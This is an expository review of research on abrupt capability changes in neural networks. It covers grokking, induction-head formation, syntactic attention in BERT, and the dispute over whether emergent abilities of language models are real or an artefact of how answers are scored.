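Nanda and colleagues used their deletions to define two progress measures that they could compute at any checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when the output scores keep only the five key frequencies. It falls as the circuit (the part of the network that carries out the algorithm) becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the output scores lack those five frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so they mostly survive removing these five. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network starts to rely on the circuit for examples it had memorised.

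| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit forms over about 8,000 epochs with no visible effect on training or test loss. Test performance jumps only in the clean-up stage, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this timing to interference from the memorising parts of the network, which on new inputs add noise that outweighs the circuit's answer. Suppose the noise adds 8 points to some wrong answer, while the circuit's score for the right answer climbs steadily from 0 to 10. The network starts answering correctly only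 when the circuit's score passes 8.

This is evidence against part 2 of the claim, since the capability jumps while the representation that produces it forms gradually. However, the network's weights become sharply more concentrated on the key frequencies during clean-up, so one aspect of the internal change speeds up at about the time of the jump.

Part 3 holds in a weaker form. The Fourier representation causes the ability, as the deletions show, but its formation doesn't explain why the ability appears suddenly. The suddenness comes from the circuit overtaking the memorised answers.

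Both progress measures require the final network's frequencies, so researchers can compute them only after training. Nanda and colleagues note that they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

### Rival explanations of the delay

Once the network gets every training example right, something other than wrong answers must keep changing it. The main theories differ on what that is.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Even after the network gets every training example right, raising the scores of the correct answers lowers the training loss further, but this usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the more efficient circuit, the one that needs smaller weights to reach the same scores. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower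 to learn, the network memorises first, and training then shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the generalising circuit needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed both trends. Below a critical dataset size, memorising should therefore require smaller weights than generalising, and a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. They found this "ungrokking" in one-layer transformers on modular addition and other tasks. Test accuracy dropped from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. The strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as the theory also predicts.

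Ungrokking shows that the generalising solution is an attractor of training only when the training set is larger than a critical size. Near that size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, apparently with both the memorising and generalising circuits active.

The famous run by Power and colleagues is an obvious problem for this theory because it used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits, though less strongly. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

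*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to a delayed change in the network's internal features. In lazy training, a network fits the data while these features stay close to their random starting point, whereas in rich training they change. On this account, grokking happens when a network starts out lazy with features that suit the task badly, fits the training data anyway, and learns better features only later. The dataset also has to be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but small enough for training loss to fall without test loss falling too.

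This theory predicts that the delay disappears if the network starts in the rich regime, regardless of weight decay. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, reports that Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in various settings. Shrinking the initial weights and enlarging the target values are two ways to start a network in the rich regime.

The lazy-to-rich theory describes a real reorganisation of features, but this is the slow part of training. In the mathematical analysis in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network first moves quickly to the lazy solution. It then drifts slowly towards smaller weights, through other solutions that fit the training data equally well. This agrees with the gradual formation of circuits in modular addition.

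Other researchers focus on the norm, the overall size of the weights. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch between training and test loss. In this account, many solutions above a certain norm fit the training data but fail on the test data, and a network that starts there generalises late because its weights take a long time to shrink. Consistent with this explanation, researchers produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules by starting with unusually large weights, though the effect was weaker than in arithmetic.

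Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, turn the idea into a formula for the delay. For the simplest training rule, it is

delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · ln(V₁/V₂),

where η is the learning rate, λ here is the strength of weight decay, and V₁ and V₂ are the squared norms of the memorising and generalising solutions. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each step shrinks the squared norm by about 0.1%, so a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 steps and a hundredfold reduction about 4,600. None of the other theories gives such a direct prediction of the time.

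Truong and Truong report a close fit for modular arithmetic. But on photographs with a coloured border that hints at the answer, the delay did not scale with 1/λ, and they had to add a further condition to explain why. The theory also has a logical gap. In it, the memorising solution has the larger norm, but one of the arguments for why training reaches that solution first depends on it having the smaller norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between norm and grokking as unclear, although the two are often correlated, and that still seems right.

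### A first-order transition in single neurons

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) propose that grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense. They consider networks trained with added noise to equilibrium, where their statistics no longer change. The control parameters are the noise, the number of examples and the width of the network, not training time. The order parameter is how strongly a single neuron's weights align with a useful feature, which in modular addition is a wave of one frequency.

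Before the transition, every neuron fluctuates around zero alignment. At the threshold, an aligned state becomes about as probable as the unaligned one, so some neurons align while others remain near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned neurons to the first droplets in a condensing vapour. For addition modulo 401, they calculate that this mixed phase begins when the noise falls to 0.227 and ends at 0.175, by which point the error has shrunk by 30%. They also trained ensembles of 200 networks of several sizes to learn a cubic function. The transition became sharper as the networks grew, as finite-size scaling requires.

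The distinctive prediction is that neurons should fall into two separate groups midway through the transition. The gradual progress measures average over the whole network, and an average can rise smoothly even if each neuron switches abruptly at its own time. The evidence for gradual circuit formation therefore doesn't rule out sudden changes in individual neurons.

The theory is weaker as an explanation of grokking itself, because it explains an abrupt change in features but leaves out the memorising plateau. Its central approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, and the modular calculation uses every pair of numbers as training data. The threshold also depends on how large the weights are before any data is taken into account, which weight decay controls, whereas Varma and colleagues found that weight decay had no effect on where ungrokking happens. These results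 are in tension, but they come from different kinds of network, so the second does not refute the theory.

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) links a threshold of this kind to the delay. Its theory covers a much simpler problem, in which a single neuron learns one hidden direction in 5,000 dimensions, and puts the threshold at about six examples per dimension. In simulations with five examples per dimension, the neuron learned nothing. With 15, it learned after a delay, and with 50, it learned quickly with almost no gap between training and test. The delay grows as the amount of data falls towards the threshold, which matches the pattern Power and colleagues found.

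### Spectral entropy as an order parameter

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked for one number that tracks the representation without requiring any knowledge of the algorithm. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 512 training examples and measured how the variance is distributed over independent directions. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of the variance, the normalised spectral entropy is

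H = −(Σ qₖ ln qₖ) / ln d,

where d is the number of dimensions, here 128. H is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all dimensions and 0 if it lies along one.

In ten runs on addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network generalised, around step 14,360. This is equivalent to a drop from 44 equally used dimensions to 19. By contrast, in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, each stage of learning brought new dimensions into use. As H fell, the activations aligned increasingly with the sines and cosines of the right answer. The change took thousands of steps, despite being called a "collapse", so it supports the view that representations form gradually.

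Truong and colleagues report that in every run H crosses a stable threshold of 0.609 before the network generalises, but their data don't support this. The threshold is the average of H at the moment of generalisation, and in one run H was still 0.654 at that moment. Their reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different criterion, a drop in H of more than 0.05 within a short window.

The intervention mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's activations throughout training. H stayed higher and generalisation came about 5,000 steps later, although the evidence for the delay was weak (p = 0.044). In a larger experiment that also kept the norm on its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 runs generalised. This is good evidence that the norm alone does not determine when generalisation occurs.

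It is less convincing as evidence that entropy does. Mixing randomly paired examples shrinks the variance in every direction by the same 18%, which leaves H unchanged. Any effect on H must therefore come indirectly, through training with corrupted activations. This corruption might delay learning for many other reasons, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out such side effects.

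They also fitted a formula for the time remaining before generalisation, which is about 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65 steps, where H is the entropy. At H = 0.709, for example, it predicts generalisation in about 5,500 steps. The forecast first came within 20% of the true time an average of 12,370 steps ahead. This lead time is weak evidence of early accuracy, because a drifting forecast can come that close by chance and the typical run lasts only about 14,000 steps. The formula explains 54% of the variance, compared with 7% for the norm, so entropy is clearly the better predictor. It is still imprecise, with a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps for a single run.

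The clearest failure is a simpler network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41. Its H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. Its activations had contracted onto dimensions unrelated to the sines and cosines of the answer, so a low-dimensional representation is not enough for generalisation. On the permutation task, the average H at generalisation was higher, at 0.655, and the early-warning criterion worked in only 5 of 10 runs.

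A follow-up, *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), shows that the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of measure. The effective rank of the input embeddings (the vectors representing each number) continued to fall for at least 10,000 steps after generalisation. In one network it was about 48 at the jump and eventually reached 12. Another network, which only partly generalised and never compressed much, was at 46 at the same point, so a single reading at the jump could not distinguish them. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations, reduced the share of compression completed by the jump from 87% to 25%.

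Truong also cites Sivasankar's measure of how well a network's Fourier components are synchronised, which reached its final level about 1,700 steps before generalisation. A researcher could therefore find that the representation changes before the jump or long after it, depending on the quantity measured, so part 2 of the claim has no clear meaning until someone specifies that quantity.

### From small tables to language models

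Language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text once or a few times, while the networks in these experiments are trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. An explanation in which the jump comes from clearing away a memorised training set therefore probably doesn't apply directly to language models, though the possibility of hidden progress may. Abrupt learning also doesn't require memorisation first. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still dropped sharply after a number of epochs.

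Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect changes to be less abrupt in realistic settings. Grokking is sharp because a network can learn an arithmetic task either by memorising, which is fast but inefficient, or by generalising, which is slow but efficient, with no solutions in between. Predicting text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the circuits for these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they form. If so, many small transitions would add up to a smooth fall in overall loss, and a jump would be visible only on a test that isolates one skill.

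Direct evidence from language models is thin. Truong and Truong suggest that larger language models gain abilities suddenly because scale narrows the gap in norm between shortcuts and structured solutions, but they have not tested this. Truong and colleagues have not measured spectral entropy in a language model, though they cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that reports grokking-like changes at different times during pretraining. The Fourier measures are even harder to apply to language models, because researchers would first need to know which algorithm the model will learn.

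## Copying and grammar: attention heads that form suddenly

Copying is one algorithm that researchers know to look for in language models. A name or phrase that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again, and transformers learn to exploit this early in training. They copy with attention heads, whose behaviour researchers can measure at every checkpoint.

### A two-step copying circuit

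An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token and each earlier token by comparing the current token's query with their keys. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's activations. With five tokens and equal scores, each token gets 20% of the attention. If one token scores 5 and the others score 0, that token gets 97%.

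Suppose a model is given A B C A B and has to predict the next token. In an early layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of C also carries "preceded by B". In a later layer, an induction head forms a query from the final B that matches any key carrying "preceded by B". Only C has such a key, so the head copies C to the output, making it the likely next token. A single ordinary attention layer can't do this, because each key would describe only the token at its own position.

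The circuit works whatever A, B and C are, so it meets one of the conditions for symbolic structure, that a role does not depend on its content. Researchers identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Language models acquire the circuit by predicting the next token, without any reward.

### When language models start to copy

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed the training of 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Their score is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

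In models with at least two layers, the score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. (A nat is a unit of loss. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability.) In the small models trained for the study, the change came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never developed induction heads or much in-context learning.

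The change was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models showed two effects that an induction head would produce. They became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They also became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The learning rate schedule alone can't have caused the bump. The small models' learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could explain the timing, but the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump.

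Simultaneous changes can still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered when the circuit could form. In their "smeared key" design, each head mixes every token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1),

where training sets the share s, which lies between 0 and 1. The key at C now contains some of B, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head, and one layer is enough. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier than usual in two-layer models.

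This is much better evidence of causation than timing alone. It isn't conclusive, because smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that depends on the preceding token. That alternative is less likely in small attention-only models, where deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such deletion results for their full-scale models, which might learn many ways of combining layers at about the same time, with induction as only one of them. Patching attention patterns, as later work did in the open Pythia language models, is a more direct test.

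In large models, induction heads do more than literal copying. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching next word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another matched lines of text by category, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines. These heads probably match tokens by similarity, and exact copying may be a special case. If so, the rule is reusable but operates on continuous representations.

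### A product of gradual parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why the circuit forms so suddenly. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on a small matching task. The network received two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture from the same class as one of the first two. It had to give the matching label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorising them.

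Accuracy first settled at 50%, when the network chose between the two labels in its context no better than chance, and then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone achieved about 98% accuracy, as did the other heads together without it.

But adding up heads does not explain the jump. When Singh and colleagues switched off all but one second-layer head for the whole of training, the network still learned the task with a jump, only later. They traced the suddenness to components inside the circuit by clamping, which means holding one part of the computation in its finished form from the start while the network learns the rest. Three parts turned out to matter:

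- the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward;
- the induction head matches its query to the right key;
- the induction head copies the label to the output.

The jump took about 200,000 training iterations in the full network and about 75,000 with the first part clamped. When only the copying remained to be learned, the loss followed a smooth exponential curve, which falls fastest at the start and has no plateau. The curve was also close to exponential when only the matching remained.

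Their toy model of this has three quantities, a, b and c, whose product is the output. In its simplest form each is a single number that should grow to 1. Gradient descent then changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc), and b and c in the same way. This resembles the two-layer network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, with one more factor. If all three numbers start at 0.1, they develop as follows:

| Time | Each part | Product |
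|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 8.0 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 9.1 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 10.0 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

If b and c are already 1, a reaches 0.5 after 0.6 time units, without a plateau. As in the two-layer network, the plateau lasts while small factors slow one another's growth. In the full network, the parts change noticeably before the product does, but they also speed up together near the end, so their growth is gradual only when each is learned in isolation.

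This supports part 2 of the claim better than modular addition did, because the internal change and the capability gain accelerate together. It also makes part 3 more precise. The circuit causes the ability, which appears suddenly because the effects of the circuit's parts multiply together.

Changing the data gave an independent check on the decomposition. More classes of pictures delayed the jump, and clamping showed that they slowed the matching but not the copying. More labels also delayed the jump, but they slowed the copying instead.

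In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space. They found that only three of these dimensions account for the induction head's emergence. The time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length. It is unclear whether the three dimensions correspond to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found.

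### A threshold in the number of training sequences

None of this settles whether the jump is a phase transition in the strict sense. A precise timescale doesn't settle it either, because a smooth crossover can also have one, as Lavie, Fischer and colleagues point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026). They developed a Bayesian theory of the circuit's first half. In their task, a single attention head has to output the previous token at every position of a random sequence.

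The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences, rather than training time. For each P, the theory determines the most probable attention pattern given the data and the distribution of weights assumed before training. Each possible pattern is a mixture of attending evenly to the whole sequence and attending only to the previous token. The order parameters are the strengths of these two components.

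With standard softmax attention, evenly spread attention and copying sit in separate valleys of an effective landscape, much as two phases of matter do in a free-energy landscape. Near P = 300, the copying valley becomes the lower one and the loss drops discontinuously, in a first-order transition.

In linear attention, a simplified design without softmax, evenly spread attention instead appears through a continuous transition at a smaller P. The head then shifts gradually towards copying as P increases. The same task can therefore produce a sharp or gradual transition, depending on whether the network uses softmax.

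Lavie and colleagues also trained networks with a standard optimiser, and the attention patterns and losses agreed closely with the theory. Every run with softmax attention reached the predicted state, but some runs with linear attention got stuck in other states, and the comparison excludes them. The agreement helps connect Bayesian transitions to real training, a link mostly missing from singular learning theory. But, like the positional–semantic result, it concerns the outcome for a given amount of data, not when copying appears during a run. In language-model pretraining, the amount of data and the training time are hard to separate because new data arrive at every step.

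The theory leaves out most of what makes an induction head. It describes a network with one layer and one head, so nothing uses the copied information. The network is trained directly to output the previous token, whereas a language model has to learn copying as a step towards predicting the next token. The tokens are independent of one another, unlike words in a text, and each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The calculation also assumes an infinitely wide network. Adding a second layer could change the type of transition.

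Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition comes without warning, so observers can't anticipate it. That seems right for someone who watches only the loss and the attention pattern. But their formula predicts the threshold, so an observer with a good theory of the task would know roughly where to expect the jump. For long sequences of length L, the threshold grows as L(ln L)², so going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises it by a factor of about 2.4.

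### Grammar in BERT

Copying is a narrow skill, and most of these experiments used synthetic tasks. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how a model learns English grammar from ordinary text. They trained BERT on Wikipedia and books, using three random seeds. BERT is a 12-layer language model that fills in hidden words from the context on both sides.

In "builds ugly nests", the word "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one such relation, and Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they took the best head for each relation and counted how often that head linked a word most strongly to its correct grammatical partner.

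They measured the ability itself with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Chen and colleagues defined each measure's onset as the point where its curve's slope increases most. In all three runs, the attention structure rose sharply and plateaued, and then grammatical accuracy jumped. Both onsets lie within one steep fall in the loss that lasts 20,000 to 30,000 steps, so they are at most that far apart. The jumps remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures, such as the attention weight on the correct word, so they are not an artefact of the scoring.

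Attention patterns show how information moves between words but not how the activations are arranged, so Chen and colleagues also estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions they locally fill, from the distances between neighbouring points. In BERT, it fell steeply just before the attention structure formed, rose abruptly after that, just before the grammatical ability appeared, and then declined for most of the remaining training. The rise before the grammatical ability contrasts with modular addition, where spectral entropy fell before the network generalised. These are different measures on different networks, but together they count against any simple rule that a representation must contract before an ability appears.

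To test causation, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Training | Loss | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

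Suppression lowered accuracy by seven points and removed the clear jump. This is probably not because the penalty made the model worse at everything, since the model with promoted structure had an even higher loss and was as accurate as the normal one.

This structure seems to be how BERT normally acquires much of its grammar, and why the gain is abrupt, but BERT can also learn grammar in other ways. Chen and colleagues go too far in describing the structure as necessary for grammatical ability. The suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's lead over guessing, so it must have had other ways to judge many sentences. Extra structure didn't improve accuracy either, and across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more of it were no better at grammar.

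In the same experiments, the structure acted as an attractor of training only after short disturbances. After a brief suppression, it formed sooner and more strongly than usual. From around step 6,000, though, the suppressed model began to learn an alternative strategy that apparently relied on more distant words. When suppression lasted well beyond that point, the structure no longer rose sharply after suppression ended. Once the network has settled into the alternative, it mostly stays there, so the outcome depends on both the starting point and the history of the run.

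### Parts that appear before the ability

If an ability depends on several parts, at least some of them should be detectable during the plateau. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in transformers, each trained on one of ten tasks, including binary addition, binary multiplication and graph search. Across 18,544 training runs, they recorded the lowest loss for each amount of computation.

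Six of the ten tasks had a clear transition, in which the loss stayed flat or fell slowly as computation increased and then dropped rapidly. No network saw the same example twice, so the transition can't come from removing memorised training examples, as it does in grokking. In this respect the experiments are closer to language-model pretraining.

Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to read intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carries in binary addition (1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1 to the next digit). The probes could read carries for the first digits before the loss began to fall, and did so better than probes on untrained networks. They call features that appear before the loss falls "quiet features". They found the same order both across networks trained with different amounts of computation and within individual runs.

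A network can have these features and perform almost no better. Each digit of a binary sum depends on three bits, the two digits being added and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that represents two of the bits but has no information about the third does no better than chance. If it gets each bit right 75% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the digit right only 56% of the time. At 90% reliability per bit, this rises to 76%, and at 99%, to 97%. As in the induction circuit, the ability depends on a product, so early progress on the parts barely improves accuracy.

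To check whether the networks use these features, Naidu and colleagues removed them by shifting the activations to the point where the probe could no longer distinguish 0 from 1. They compared this with the effect of removing a random direction. Removing the carry lowered accuracy by an extra 41 percentage points in 16-bit addition, 50 points in 32-bit and 75 points in 64-bit. In the graph search, removing the queue of places still to visit lowered accuracy by 44 points.

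Removing other features had weaker or inconsistent effects. Removing the next digit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition, but it lowered performance by 93 points in 32-bit addition and by 6 points in 64-bit addition. The networks may store this digit in several places, in which case deleting one copy is a poor test of its importance.

Deleting features can lower accuracy only in a network that already has some success at the task, so the deletions show what trained networks use, but not whether features present during the plateau caused the later jump. For many quiet features, the probes became less accurate again after the loss had fallen, so networks trained with more computation may encode the same information differently. To show that the early encoding matters, researchers would have to remove it during the plateau and check whether the jump is delayed.

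### Between one checkpoint and the next

How abrupt a change looks depends on how often researchers save the weights. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, so the rise between 1 and 3 billion tokens spans some 40 checkpoints. The rise is steep compared with the whole run, but gradual enough to follow in detail.

The full-scale models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each saved after twice as many training steps as the one before. In all but the two largest models, the relevant checkpoints come at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. With checkpoints this far apart, a change that took 2 billion tokens would look much like one that took 200 million, and induction heads could have formed a billion tokens before or after in-context learning improved without anyone noticing. Each model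 was also trained only once. The evidence that the two changes happened at the same time is therefore much weaker for the large models than for the small ones.

The BERT experiments have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues had fewer checkpoints around the time the attention structure formed, and they acknowledge that changes that look simultaneous may have happened one after another. A separate set of BERT models with public checkpoints had both the attention structure and most of the grammatical gain by 20,000 steps, but there are too few earlier checkpoints to show which came first.

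Within these limits, the internal change never clearly comes after the ability, and with finer measurements some part of it usually comes first. How early it appears depends on what researchers measure. A carry bit is one part of addition, so probes find it while the loss is still flat. The standard test for an induction head measures whether the head attends to the right token, which requires the previous-token head and the matching to work together. Most of the copying mechanism is already in place when a network passes this test, so the score rises at about the same time as the ability.

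## Capability jumps across model sizes, seeds and checkpoints

The experiments on copying and grammar followed individual networks through training, but the popular idea that language models gain abilities suddenly comes mostly from comparing fully trained models of different sizes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The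 paper calls these changes phase transitions, loosely meaning dramatic changes that nobody could have foreseen by studying smaller systems.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers, as in the earlier example of ten-step sums. If a ten-token answer earns a point only when every token is right, and errors are independent, a model with per-token accuracy p earns the point with probability p¹⁰:

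| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score climbs from near zero to nearly perfect. In the general version, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights, N. The probability that a token is right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α below zero, and an answer of L tokens is right with probability p^L. This formula has no threshold in N. It assumes that token errors are independent, which is not true of real answers, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

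Multiple-choice grading can produce even sharper jumps. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1. The squared distance between that probability and 1, a version of the Brier score, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. Small test sets can also hide a low success rate. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 such questions.

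Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two grading methods. More persuasively, LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

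The two sides disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, models assigned steadily more probability to the correct text as they grew, even while their scores stayed near random. They thought this only partly explained the jumps, in part because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long sequence of correct tokens.

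Exact-match scores often matter most in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A jump in such a score is therefore a real capability gain. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the gain doesn't require an abrupt change inside the model, so anyone using a benchmark jump as evidence of reorganisation must first rule out gradual change inside the model as the cause.

### Jumps under continuous scores

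The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet among the tasks where jumps remain when the scoring metric changes. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total improvement by the typical improvement between neighbouring model sizes. For four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the last step is an obvious jump.

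The most systematic evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, and plotted performance on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Performance on eight tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and maths word problems in English and Chinese), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights followed the same curve. Size seems to matter mainly because it helps a model reach a lower loss.

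On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gives to the right option, which stayed flat until the threshold too. The Brier score, where lower is better, gave less clear evidence of a jump because it improved before the threshold as well as after it. They argue that this early improvement need not mean that the model was learning the task. For example, with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right one. So smooth progress on a continuous score can be an artifact of the metric, as can a jump on a thresholded score.

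These results make a pure metric artefact unlikely for MMLU. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the score curve followed by a gradual climb, and scores don't show what happened in the activations.

Two other papers report abrupt changes in continuous quantities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several measures that change abruptly at the same point in training. Some, such as word length and vocabulary, describe the text rather than the network, so they don't explain why the output changed. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), performance on a special set of tests swings back and forth between checkpoints, even when scored by the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, while performance on ten common datasets remains stable. If an ability can come and go like this, a rise between two checkpoints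 is weak evidence that the model has settled into a new state.

### Same size, different seeds

Most scaling curves show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size, identical except for the seed. The training problems involved adding numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test problems used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

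A researcher who trains one model per size can therefore see a jump even when the average score rises steadily. Suppose failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 95%, and the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four model sizes. The average score then rises from 23% to 41%, 59% and 77%, but the most common score is 5% at the first two sizes and 95% at the last two. With one run per size, there is a 54% chance of seeing a single jump, and the model size at which it appears is partly luck. There is also a 39% chance that at least one larger model will score lower than a smaller one.

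The addition results are similar. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where success suddenly became possible. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a curve based on one run per size would put the threshold too high.

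The runs still formed two groups when each answer was scored by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure used to check whether the grouping was an artefact of the metric.

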